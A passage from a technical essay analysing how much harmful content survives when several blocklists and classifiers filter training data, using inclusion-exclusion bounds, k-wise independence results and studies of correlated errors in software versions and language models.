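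| 6 | 0.156 (upper) | 0.289 (lower) |
| 7 | 0.130 (lower) | 0.441 (upper) |
| 8 | 0.137 (upper) | 0.397 (lower) |
| 9 | 0.135 (lower) | 0.408 (upper) |
| True share | 0.135 | 0.406 |

*Bounds on the share of harmful documents that survive a blocklist, with independent terms and an average of two hits.*

Requiring a second hit triples the share of harmful documents that survive, from 13.5% to 40.6%, because it also keeps the 27.1% with exactly one hit. But the developer loses much less harmless text. If harmless documents average 0.1 hits, the share flagged falls from 9.5% to 0.5%.

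Terms that appear together can affect the two rules in opposite ways. Suppose the 6,178 terms come in pairs that always occur together, such as a name and its abbreviation. A document with an average of two hits then has none 36.8% of the time and at least two otherwise. Under a one-hit rule, the share of harmful documents that survive rises from 13.5% to 36.8%. Under a two-hit rule, it falls from 40.6% to 36.8%, because every mention now counts twice. The doubling also makes the two-hit rule flag 4.9% of harmless documents instead of 0.5%, which removes most of the benefit of requiring two hits.

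### Terms that cluster by subject

Terms on real blocklists do not occur independently. In the random sample of 100 terms that O'Brien and colleagues print, at least five name coronaviruses or groups of them, and three name versions of adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to deliver genes into cells. A virology paper is likely to contain several related terms, while a harmful document that describes a method in everyday language may contain almost none.

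Suppose that half of the harmful documents average 12 hits and the other half average 1, and that the terms appear independently within each half. If the filter removes every document with at least two hits, almost nothing in the first half survives. In the second half, 73.6% of the documents have no more than one hit, so about 37% of all harmful documents survive. A developer who assumed that all harmful documents averaged 6.5 hits, the overall mean, would expect only 1.1% to survive.

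The correlation between any two terms in this example is tiny. If the terms are equally common, it is about 0.0008, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with a test set of some 10,000 harmful documents, like the one O'Brien's team used. But the remainders from all 19 million pairs add up to about 15 times the number of harmful documents, so the fundamental lemma gives no guarantee here. The product estimate failed for the same reason in the three-filter case, where there were only a few pairs but their correlations were large.

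The dependence is much easier to detect from the total number of hits per document. If thousands of rare terms were independent, the variance of this total would be about equal to its mean, which is 6.5 here. With the two kinds of document, the variance is about 37.

The truncated sums would remain valid with the true overlaps instead of predicted ones, but they would need many more levels. Even for a one-hit rule, the level 2 bound is about 31 times the number of harmful documents. The sum comes within one percentage point of the true share only at level 33, because documents with a dozen or more hits belong to a very large number of groups.

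If the developer could separate the two kinds of document, the Poisson estimate would work for each half, and adding the results would give the correct 37%. But this requires knowing which harmful documents use few of the listed terms, and a blocklist is least able to find those.

The real blocklist could have 98% recall whether its hits are spread evenly or unevenly across harmful documents. If the hits followed a single Poisson distribution, an average of about 5.8 per document would produce the observed 2% miss rate. The same miss rate would result if 97.3% of the documents had so many hits that the filter never missed them and the other 2.7% averaged one hit.

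The difference would matter in a corpus with another mix of documents. If documents averaging one hit made up half the harmful text instead of 2.7%, the miss rate would rise from 2% to 37%. Shorter documents could have a similar effect, even without clustering by subject. If hits were proportional to length, harmful documents a tenth as long as those in the test would average about 0.58 hits, and the two-hit rule would miss 88% of them.

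## Which guarantees hold when only some overlaps are known?

Truncated sums can give much weaker bounds than the overlaps they use allow. In the three-filter case, truncation at level 2 gave an upper bound of 79% on the survivors, although the same pairwise figures limit them to 3%. Since at least 1854, when George Boole wrote about the problem, mathematicians have looked for the best bound that a given set of overlaps allows. Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff (2008), in *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1*, point out that truncated sums often give bounds far from the best one.

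### Miss rates alone

Suppose a developer knows each filter's miss rate but nothing about the overlaps. Under any-flag removal, a surviving document has passed every filter, so the share of harmful documents that survive is at most the smallest miss rate. That share is also at least 100% minus the sum of the catch rates, because the filters together cannot catch more than that sum. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. In the three-filter case, the catch rates add up to 270%, so the lower bound is zero and between 0 and 10% of the harmful documents survive.

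If three filters each miss 10% of the harmful documents, anywhere from 0% to 10% can survive all three, and the miss rates alone cannot narrow that range. The full 10% survives if all three miss the same documents, such as the hardest to detect, and nothing survives if each filter misses a different 10%.

An extra filter with unknown overlaps therefore improves the guarantee only if it misses less than the best filter already in use. Adding a second filter that misses 12% to one that misses 10% leaves the bound at 10%, and so does adding twenty such filters. A second filter that misses 8% lowers the bound to 8%, but running that filter alone would give the same guarantee. If the developer already knows that some pair jointly misses only 3%, a new filter has to miss less than 3% by itself to improve the guarantee. The extra filters may well help in practice, but the developer can't establish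 that from their miss rates alone.

Gorbett and colleagues define coverage, which measures this help directly. For two models, it is the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. For two filters, it is the share of the better filter's misses that the other catches, which equals 1 − (joint miss rate / smaller miss rate). Each pair in the three-filter case has a coverage of 70%. Two filters with miss rates of 10% could have any coverage from 0 to 100%.

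Under escalation, the share of survivors is at least the largest miss rate and at most the sum of the miss rates, or 100% if the sum is larger. With the same three filters as stages, it lies between 10% and 30%. The best case is now the one where the misses overlap most, and the worst is the one where they overlap least. An extra stage with unknown overlaps can therefore increase the share of survivors by up to its whole miss rate.

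### Solving for the worst case

With three filters, each harmful document has one of eight patterns of catches and misses. Let s be the share of documents that all three filters miss. In the three-filter case, the known figures fix every other pattern once we choose s:

- Each pair jointly misses 3%, so 3% − s are missed by that pair and caught by the third filter.
- Each filter misses 10% in total, which leaves 4% + s that it alone misses.
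- The remaining 79% − s are caught by all three filters.

None of these shares can be negative, so s can be at most 3%. Every value of s from 0 to 3% gives a possible set of eight shares. The pairwise figures therefore guarantee that at most 3% of the harmful documents survive any-flag removal, and no tighter upper bound can be proved from them.

| What the developer knows | Survivors, any-flag removal | Survivors, escalation |
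|---|---|---|
| Miss rates | 0% to 10% | 10% to 30% |
| Miss rates and pairwise overlaps | 0% to 3% | 21% to 24% |

*Best possible bounds in the three-filter case.*

With n filters there are 2ⁿ patterns, and each known miss rate or overlap is a linear equation in their shares. Finding the largest possible s is therefore a linear programme, the same kind of problem that Heath-Brown used to explain the limits of sieves. Theodore Hailperin put Boole's problem in this form in 1965, although *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion* (Linial and Nisan, 1990) credits S. M. Kwerel with the first use of linear programming here, in 1975. In 1988, András Prékopa described the form of the best solutions when we know only the sums of the overlaps of each order.

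Using only those sums makes the programme much smaller, because we can group documents by the number of filters that catch them. This gives n + 1 unknown shares instead of 2ⁿ, so twenty filters need 21 unknowns instead of more than a million. However, the sums can leave out useful information. Suppose three filters each miss 10%, and their pairs jointly miss 1%, 4% and 4%. The sums are the same as in the three-filter case, so they give the same bound of 3%. But no more than 1% can survive, because one pair jointly misses only 1%, and the full programme gives this tighter bound.

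### The Dawson–Sankoff formula

Solving the dual of this programme gives a short proof of the bound. Let t be the number of filters that catch a document. We look for a function of t that equals 1 at t = 0 and is at least 0 at t = 1, 2, …, n. Its average over the harmful documents is then at least the share of survivors, because each survivor contributes 1 and every other document contributes at least 0.

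We must also be able to compute the function's average from the known overlaps. S₁ is the sum of the catch rates and S₂ is the sum of the pairwise overlaps, all measured as shares of the harmful documents. A document that t filters catch lies in t(t − 1)/2 pairwise overlaps, so the average of t is S₁ and the average of t(t − 1)/2 is S₂. These two sums therefore determine the average of any quadratic function of t.

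Take a quadratic with zeros at two neighbouring whole numbers, a and a + 1:

(t − a)(t − a − 1) / (a(a + 1)).

It equals 1 at t = 0. It is negative only between a and a + 1, where t has no possible values. Expanding it and taking the average gives

survivors ≤ 1 − 2S₁/(a + 1) + 2S₂/(a(a + 1)).

Donald Dawson and David Sankoff published this bound in 1967. The best choice of a is 1 plus 2S₂/S₁ rounded down, which gives the lowest upper bound that follows from S₁ and S₂ alone. In the three-filter case, S₁ is 2.7 and S₂ is 2.49, so 2S₂/S₁ is about 1.84 and a is 2. The bound is 1 − 1.8 + 0.83 = 0.03, or 3%.

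With a = 1, the formula becomes 1 − S₁ + S₂, which is Brun's sum truncated at level 2. This truncation uses a quadratic that is zero for documents caught by one or two filters. When the filters are good, documents caught by all or nearly all of them are the most common, so the quadratic should be zero for those instead.

Cheng gives a way to tighten the upper bound from the truncated sum. If the developer knows the share of documents caught by some larger number of filters, or a lower limit for that share, they can subtract a multiple of it from the bound. With three filters, the multiple is 1. The pairwise figures imply that at least 76% of the harmful documents are caught by all three filters, so the bound falls from 79% back to 3%.

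For escalation, we apply the same formula to misses. Their sums are 0.30 and 0.09, so the best value of a is 1, and truncation already gives the best lower bound, 21%.

### Turán's sieve and the Chung–Erdős bound

Number theorists also have a sieve that uses only pairwise overlaps. In 1934 Pál Turán used an argument about variance to show that most integers up to x have close to log log x different prime factors. The same argument bounds how many elements a set of rules leaves behind.

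Let μ be the average number of filters that catch a harmful document, and V the variance of that number. A survivor has t = 0, so its squared distance from the average is μ². If a share s of the documents survive, they alone contribute s·μ² to the variance. Therefore s·μ² ≤ V, and

survivors ≤ V/μ².

In the three-filter case, μ = S₁ = 2.7. The average of t² is 2S₂ + S₁ = 7.68, so V = 7.68 − μ² = 7.68 − 7.29 = 0.39. The bound is V/μ² = 0.39/7.29, or 5.3%.

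Kai Lai Chung and Paul Erdős published a slightly stronger inequality in 1952. Survivors contribute nothing to the average of t, so it comes entirely from the caught documents. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that μ² is at most the share of caught documents times the average of t². Hence

survivors ≤ 1 − μ²/(V + μ²) = V/(V + μ²).

This gives 0.39/7.68, or 5.1%. The Chung–Erdős bound is below Turán's whenever V is positive, and it can never exceed 100%, as Turán's can.

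Turán's bound and the Chung–Erdős bound also come from quadratics, but each quadratic has a double zero. For Turán's bound, the zero is at the average of t, 2.7. For the Chung–Erdős bound, it is at the average of t² divided by the average of t, or about 2.84.

| Bound | Zeros | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Upper bound on survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at level 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 79% |
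| Turán | 2.7, twice | 0.396 | 0.067 | 0.012 | 5.3% |
| Chung–Erdős | 2.84, twice | 0.420 | 0.088 | 0.003 | 5.1% |
| Dawson–Sankoff | 2 and 3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

*How much each method counts a document that t of the three filters catch. All four count a survivor as 1.*

A quadratic with a double zero never goes below zero, even between whole numbers. This unnecessary restriction raises the bound from 3% to about 5% with three filters, but it hardly matters with thousands of rules. In the earlier blocklist example with two kinds of harmful document, truncation at level 2 under a one-hit rule gave a useless bound of about 31 times the number of harmful documents. The Chung–Erdős and Dawson–Sankoff bounds use the same overlaps and both give 46.5%, which is still poor compared with the true survivor share of 18.4%.

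But more filters of the same kind may not help. Suppose 2.4% of harmful documents get past every filter the developer could build, and each filter independently misses 7.8% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of all harmful documents, and each pair jointly misses 3%, as in the three-filter case. At least 2.4% survive however many filters are added, so no bound that uses only these miss rates and pairwise figures can go lower. With up to 13 filters, the best such bound stays at exactly 3%.

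### When every small group is independent

Finding no correlation between the errors of any two filters does not justify multiplying the miss rates of three. Suppose three filters all miss the same 1% of harmful documents, each also misses a different 9% that the other two catch, and all three catch the remaining 72%. Each filter misses 10% and each pair jointly misses 1%, as independence predicts. But 1% of the harmful documents survive all three filters, ten times the 0.1% that would survive if all three were independent.

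Filters are k-wise independent if every group of at most k of them is independent. Computer scientists study this condition because many randomised algorithms work almost as well with k-wise independent bits as with fully independent ones, and k-wise independent bits take much less randomness to generate. In *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1*, Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024) study the highest possible probability that all n bits equal 1. If each bit represents a filter and a 1 means the filter missed a harmful item, this probability is the largest share of harmful data that can survive all n filters.

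If each of n filters misses a share p of the harmful data, and any k of them miss independently, then those k jointly miss a share pᵏ. Data that survives all n filters must also get past those k, so at most pᵏ survives. Berend and colleagues prove that this simple bound is the best possible exactly when p ≤ 1/(n − k + 1). For filters that each miss 10%, pairwise independence (k = 2) therefore guarantees only that at most 1% survives, for any number of filters from 2 to 11.

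The five independent filters that each catch 90% illustrate how much truncation loses here.

| Highest order of overlap known | Upper bound from truncation | Best possible upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 460% | 1% |
| 3 | 460% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

*Five independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful documents. At orders 1 to 3, the truncation column uses the highest even level available.*

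For order 4, the best polynomial has zeros at 2, 3, 4 and 5, while truncation puts them at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under the best polynomial, documents caught by exactly one filter, which are very rare, each count as a fifth of a survivor. Under truncation, the far more common documents that all five filters catch each count as a full survivor. Peled and colleagues quote a general result of Prékopa's that, for any even order, there is a best polynomial whose zeros come in pairs of neighbouring whole numbers. This result covers both the order 4 case and the Dawson–Sankoff formula.

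Beyond 1/p + k − 1 filters, extra ones start to improve the guarantee, though slowly. For 21 pairwise-independent filters with miss rates of 10%, the pairwise formula from Berend's team allows up to 0.53% of harmful documents to survive. Full independence would leave 10⁻²¹ of them. Peled and colleagues show that for a fixed even k and a fixed miss rate, the largest possible share of survivors falls in proportion to n^(−k/2) as the number of filters n grows. With pairwise independence, doubling a large number of filters therefore only halves that share.

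These results concern filters that share one miss rate, but a more general theorem allows any mixture of rates. *Efficient Approximation of Product Distributions* (Even, Goldreich and colleagues, 1998) records the group's earlier result that, under k-wise independence, the probability of any joint outcome differs from its fully independent value by at most 2^(−Ω(k)). This bound shrinks exponentially in k, at an unspecified rate. The error is additive, so it is measured in percentage points of all harmful documents, not as a percentage of the survivors.

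Chari, Rohatgi and Srinivasan, in *Improved Algorithms via Approximations of Probability Distributions*, prove a version with explicit constants. The difference between the true share of survivors and the product of the miss rates is at most

2⁻ᵏ + e^(1 − k/(2e)),

where e is about 2.718. The proof has two cases. If the catch rates add up to no more than k/(2e), stopping the inclusion–exclusion sum at order k leaves an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, as in Brun's pure sieve. If they add up to more than that, we ignore some of the filters until the sum is just below this limit. The remaining filters already leave few survivors, and the ignored ones can only remove more.

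For k up to 5, this bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. It falls to 0.1% only at k = 43. With 100,000 harmful documents, even an error of 0.1% is 100 documents, which could be far more than the number of survivors the product predicts. For strong filters, the simple bound pᵏ is much better, and three independent filters that each miss 10% are enough to guarantee 0.1%. The theorem is more useful for long lists of weak rules.

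If the groups are only approximately independent, Chari and colleagues add the sizes of all the remainders up to order k to the error. For correlated filters, this added error makes the bound useless, as it did for the fundamental lemma.

Gopalan and Yehudayoff (2014), in *Inequalities and tail bounds for elementary symmetric polynomials with applications*, obtain a smaller error when the filters' results vary little from document to document. Let σ² be the sum of p(1 − p) over all the filters, where p is now each filter's own miss rate. The error, which is again additive, is then at most (c₁σ)^(c₂k) for some constants c₁ and c₂ that they do not compute. The earlier methods expand the product around the case where no filter catches anything, but this one expands it around the average results, so its terms are small when each filter nearly always gives the same result. The condition is restrictive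 because σ² grows with every filter that catches some harmful documents and misses others. For five filters with miss rates of 10%, σ² is 0.45.

### The threshold near √n

Linial and Nisan dropped the assumption of independence. They asked how much two collections of n rules can differ in the number of elements they catch if all their overlaps up to order k are equal. In the simplest case, k = 1, the totals can differ by a factor of 100 when each collection has 100 rules that each catch 1% of the elements. The rules in one collection could all catch the same 1%, while those in the other could together catch everything.

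The ratio can be as large as a constant times n/k² when k is below about √n. Once k is well above √n, the two numbers agree to within a factor of 1 + O(e^(−2k/√n)), so the error falls quickly as k grows. For 100 rules, the change comes at around k = 10.

Linial and Nisan prove this with polynomials like the quadratics above. They need a polynomial of degree k that equals 1 at t = 0 and stays as close to zero as possible from t = 1 to t = n. Chebyshev polynomials are almost ideal because each stays between −1 and 1 on one interval and grows very fast outside it. We stretch that interval to run from 1 to n, then divide the polynomial by its value at 0. This value is about cosh(2k/√n), which is close to 1 until k reaches about √n and then grows exponentially. The larger it is, the closer the divided polynomial stays to zero from 1 to n.

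The same calculation limits the gap between the two collections' shares of survivors. With 100 filters, the gap is at most 42 percentage points if all the overlaps up to order 10 agree, 7 points at order 20, and 1 point at order 30. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ overlaps of order 30, so no developer could list them, though a sample of documents would be enough to estimate their sum. These figures are worst cases over all possible catch rates. The joint miss rate of a few strong filters will usually give a better bound. Linial and Nisan also prove that small errors in the overlaps can make this method fail, which matters for any developer who estimates overlaps by sampling.

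The error in this theorem is relative to the number of documents caught, so the theorem is much less useful for estimating the small number that survive. If filters catch 99,900 of 100,000 harmful documents, a 1% error in the number caught is 999 documents, about ten times the number of survivors.

*Computing the probability of intersection* (2025) proves that the probability that none of n events occurs can be computed to within a relative error ε from overlaps of order up to e^(O(Δ))·ln(n/ε), where Δ limits how many other events each event depends on. If each event is a filter catching a harmful document, this probability is the fraction of harmful documents that survive, so the error is small relative to the survivors themselves. The theorem also requires the events to be rare, which rules out strong classifiers, since they catch most harmful documents. It might apply to a list of rare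 terms, each related to only a few others.

### Filters that agree on every overlap but one

Even knowing every overlap except the one among all the filters may not determine whether any harmful documents survive. Suppose ten filters each miss half of the harmful documents in two collections. In the first collection, an even number of filters miss each document, and in the second, an odd number do. Within each collection, all the possible patterns of misses are equally common.

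In both collections, the results of any nine filters can form 512 patterns, all equally common, because the tenth filter's result makes the total even or odd as required. Every group of nine or fewer filters is therefore exactly independent. Of the 1,023 overlaps, counting each filter's own catches as one, 1,022 are the same in both collections and equal to what independence predicts.

The two collections still have different numbers of survivors. Ten is even, so one document in 512 gets past all ten filters in the first collection, while none does in the second. If each collection has 100,000 harmful documents, about 195 survive in the first, but multiplying the miss rates predicts about 98 for either collection. Gopalan and Yehudayoff use the same construction to show that (n − 1)-wise independence does not determine the average of a product of n random signs. The construction also resembles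 Selberg's even and odd sets of integers.

Linial and Nisan prove that no example can produce a larger additive gap. If two collections passed through n filters agree on all overlaps of fewer than n filters, their shares of survivors differ by at most 2^(1 − n), which is 25 percentage points for three filters and 0.2 for ten. This limit halves with each added filter, but the relative gap does not shrink, because one collection can have survivors while the other has none.

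When every group of n − 1 out of n strong filters is independent, little uncertainty remains about the share of harmful documents that survives. Berend and colleagues show that ten such filters, each with a miss rate of 10%, would let through a share of at most 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ under full independence. In a corpus with 100,000 harmful documents, both shares amount to far less than one document.

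The same ambiguity can be much larger when filters are correlated. In the three-filter case, s can increase by one document while every miss rate and pairwise overlap stays the same. Each group that exactly one filter misses also gains one document, while each group that exactly two miss and the group that all three catch lose one each. With 100,000 harmful documents, repeating this exchange can raise the number of survivors from zero to 3,000.

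## How strongly do learned filters fail on the same documents?

In the three-filter case, the miss rates and pairwise overlaps allow anything from 0 to 3% of harmful documents to survive. Where a real set of filters falls in that range depends on why they miss documents. If their mistakes have common causes, the low end is implausible. Software engineers developed the standard account of such causes in the 1980s, while studying whether programs written separately for the same job would fail independently.

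### Documents that are hard for every filter

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could have written a given program. They assign each input the share of these programmers whose program would fail on it. For filters, the corresponding number is the difficulty θ of a harmful document. It is the chance that a filter picked at random from all those that the same kind of development process could have produced would miss the document.

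Suppose the developer picks two such filters separately. They both miss a document of difficulty θ with probability θ². Each filter's expected miss rate m is the average of θ over the harmful documents, so the expected joint miss rate is the average of θ², or

m² + Var(θ).

The two filters err independently on any single document, and their errors become dependent only when we average over documents of different difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins.

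The effect is much larger when a few documents are very hard to detect. Suppose 80% of harmful documents each have a 1% chance of getting past a given filter, and the other 20% each have a 40% chance.

| Number of filters | Expected joint miss rate | Product of the miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.0005% |

*Harmful documents that get past every filter when 20% of them are hard.*

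The first filter removes nearly all the easy documents, so about 91% of the harmful documents it misses are hard. The second filter misses 36% of these, although it would miss only 8.8% of all harmful documents. Every later filter misses close to 40% of what reaches it. The error correlation between two filters is 0.30 in this example.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs drawn this way fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur. Low difficulty on every input does not guarantee independence. In one of their illustrations, about 99% of inputs make no program in the population fail, and each of the rest makes at most a tenth of the programs fail. Two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With majority voting, 17 programs would be needed to bring the failure rate below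 one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

These results are averages over all the filters a developer might have ended up with. The model therefore gives an expectation for similar filters, but it doesn't guarantee the result for a given pair, which may have no misses in common.

That expectation narrows the range for three filters. If all three come from one population, the average of θ is 10%, the average of θ² is 3%, and the expected share of documents that survives is the average of θ³. This share is smallest, at 0.9%, if a third of the documents have a difficulty of 30% and no filter ever misses the rest. It is largest, at about 2.5%, in the earlier example where 2.4% of documents get past every filter that anyone could build. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.1%, which is well below this range.

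### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

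Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. The discrepancy grows with the number of programs failing together. Under independence, three or more would have failed on fewer than one case in the million, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

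Programs written at different universities also failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

Programmers who worked separately made some of the same mistakes. To check whether three radar points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested only whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which causes errors in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision.

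Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the many common faults. Parts of the problem may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or debugging may remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones. The second explanation could apply to filters too. If a developer corrects every miss found in a labelled test set, the misses that the set does not reveal remain, and two filters corrected against the same set would tend to keep the same ones.

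The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warn that its result may not extend to others. They conclude that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than independence predicts, not that the versions are useless. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

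### Filters that find different documents hard

Larger differences between filters could help more. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. An input then has a separate difficulty for each method. If a developer draws one filter from method A and one from method B, the expected joint miss rate is

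m_A·m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Littlewood and Miller show that, at least in theory, versions built by different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, with the operating environment in place of the input.

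Suppose one fifth of harmful documents are hard for filters built by method A, and a different fifth are hard for filters built by method B. As before, a filter has a 40% chance of missing a document that is hard for it and a 1% chance of missing any other. Each filter still misses 8.8% of harmful documents, but only 0.17% get past both, compared with 0.8% if the filters' errors were independent and 3.2% if both filters were built by the same method.

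The advantage disappears quickly if the hard documents overlap. When half of the documents that are hard for A are also hard for B, the joint miss rate is 1.7%, twice the independent value. The joint miss rate equals the independent value when a fifth of A's hard documents are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance.

A keyword list and a trained classifier work differently, but whether they miss different documents has to be tested. A harmful page written in everyday language might get past the list because it lacks the technical terms, and past the classifier because it looks nothing like a scientific paper.

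### How often language models are wrong together

Many newer filters use language models, either to classify documents directly or to label training examples for a smaller classifier. Most evidence on the errors that language models share comes from tasks in which they answer questions or judge text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

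This statistic shows that models have similar misconceptions, but it does not give a joint miss rate. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. A filter can miss a harmful document in only one way, so two filters that both miss it always agree.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured joint errors directly by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the error correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

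All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all nine being wrong on at least one item would have been about 4%.

Kohli converts the average correlation ρ into a number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 2.18 for the nine models. This formula describes how much averaging votes reduces random error. Any-flag removal depends instead on how often all the models are wrong at once, and by that measure the nine were equivalent to about 2.6 independent models with the same typical error rate.

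Eckhardt and Lee's model fits these results closely. Suppose difficulty varies across items according to a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1 set by two numbers. If we choose the two numbers to match the nine models' average error rate and average correlation, Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that all nine are wrong on 47 items and all nine are right on 288. Kohli counted 51 and 290, neither of which we used to choose the two numbers.

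Items that are difficult in this sense need not be difficult for people. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and calculated how accurate a majority vote would be if the models erred independently within each group. The actual vote was 22 percentage points less accurate, and human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Part of the rest came from a shared bias toward predicting contradictions where people saw none. Such mistakes made up about half of the errors on the items that all nine models got wrong. A developer therefore could not make the filters' errors independent by sorting harmful documents by how hard they look to a human reader.

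Average correlations may also understate how often a large group fails together. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the overlap in errors between each pair predicted 2.3%. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but even the lower end of its 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%) exceeds the prediction. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that makes all the models fail at once, which pairwise figures cannot represent. In the three-filter case, such a cause would push the share of harmful documents that survive towards the upper end of its range.

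Combining models still helped. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models was wrong on 7.7% of questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3%. If the models had been filters, and a flag from any one of them were enough to remove a document, the other fourteen would together have caught a little over half of what the best one missed.

### Pairing models from different families

A second model from another developer might make different errors from the first. Three groups have compared how strongly errors correlate within and across model families. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 15 open-weight models from five families. The probes judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The group counted how often two probes both accepted a false claim, which corresponds to two filters both passing a harmful document.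 *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges.

| Study and setting | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Josef Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
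| Josef Chen, harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

*Average error correlation between two models or judges.*

In every comparison, models from different families make less correlated errors than models from the same family, but the correlation is still substantial. The difference is largest in *SynthAVE*, where some judges in the same family differed only in their prompts. Its 21 judges amounted to about 2.6 effective votes by Kohli's formula, and adding a new prompt for an existing model helped little compared with adding a new family. Two filters that use the same model with different instructions are therefore likely to miss many of the same documents.

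The lower correlation did not reliably reduce joint errors. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, two probes of the first type accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. For the second type, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. This is partly because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. Without these models, the second type's rate was 8.4% both within and across families, while the first type's rate was still about one point lower across families.

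The gain is small because correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors in these data, so cutting it by a fifth or a quarter reduces the total by only about a tenth. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a second filter would do better with an accurate one from the same family than an inaccurate one from a different family.

The same pattern appeared when Gorbett's team compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. After the researchers adjusted both to accept the same number of claims, joint errors fell from 13.3% with the answers to 9.1% with the first type of probe. The improvement came almost entirely from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. On average, the second probe still caught only about 40% of the better probe's mistakes. The three-filter example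 is therefore relatively optimistic, because its second filter catches 70% of what the first misses.

### A second stage that repeats the first

Filtering pipelines often use a fast classifier first and a larger language model second. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether two such stages make different mistakes. For the first stage, they used two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. For the second, they used three language models that reason before answering. All five models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

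The researchers examined the errors each decision model was most confident about. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Higher-priced language models from the same companies also repeated these errors.

Combining the stages therefore improved accuracy very little. The first stage kept its high-confidence verdicts and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. Even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the correct answers, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Confident errors never reach the second stage in such a system, and the second stage would usually have repeated them.

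The human ratings in most of these benchmarks are subjective, so some of the shared errors may be differences in scoring convention. For instance, on six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Errors could overlap less on questions with more definite answers, such as whether a document explains how to culture a particular virus.

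Confident errors still matter most for a cautious filter. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used passes a document only when no part of it scores above about 1%, so any harmful document it misses is one it confidently judged harmless. If the pattern that Rao and Callison-Burch found carries over to filters, lowering the threshold removes the documents on which a second filter would have helped most and leaves those it is also likely to miss. This is an inference from a different task, and nobody has reported the corresponding figure for the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used.

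### What the two filtering projects measured

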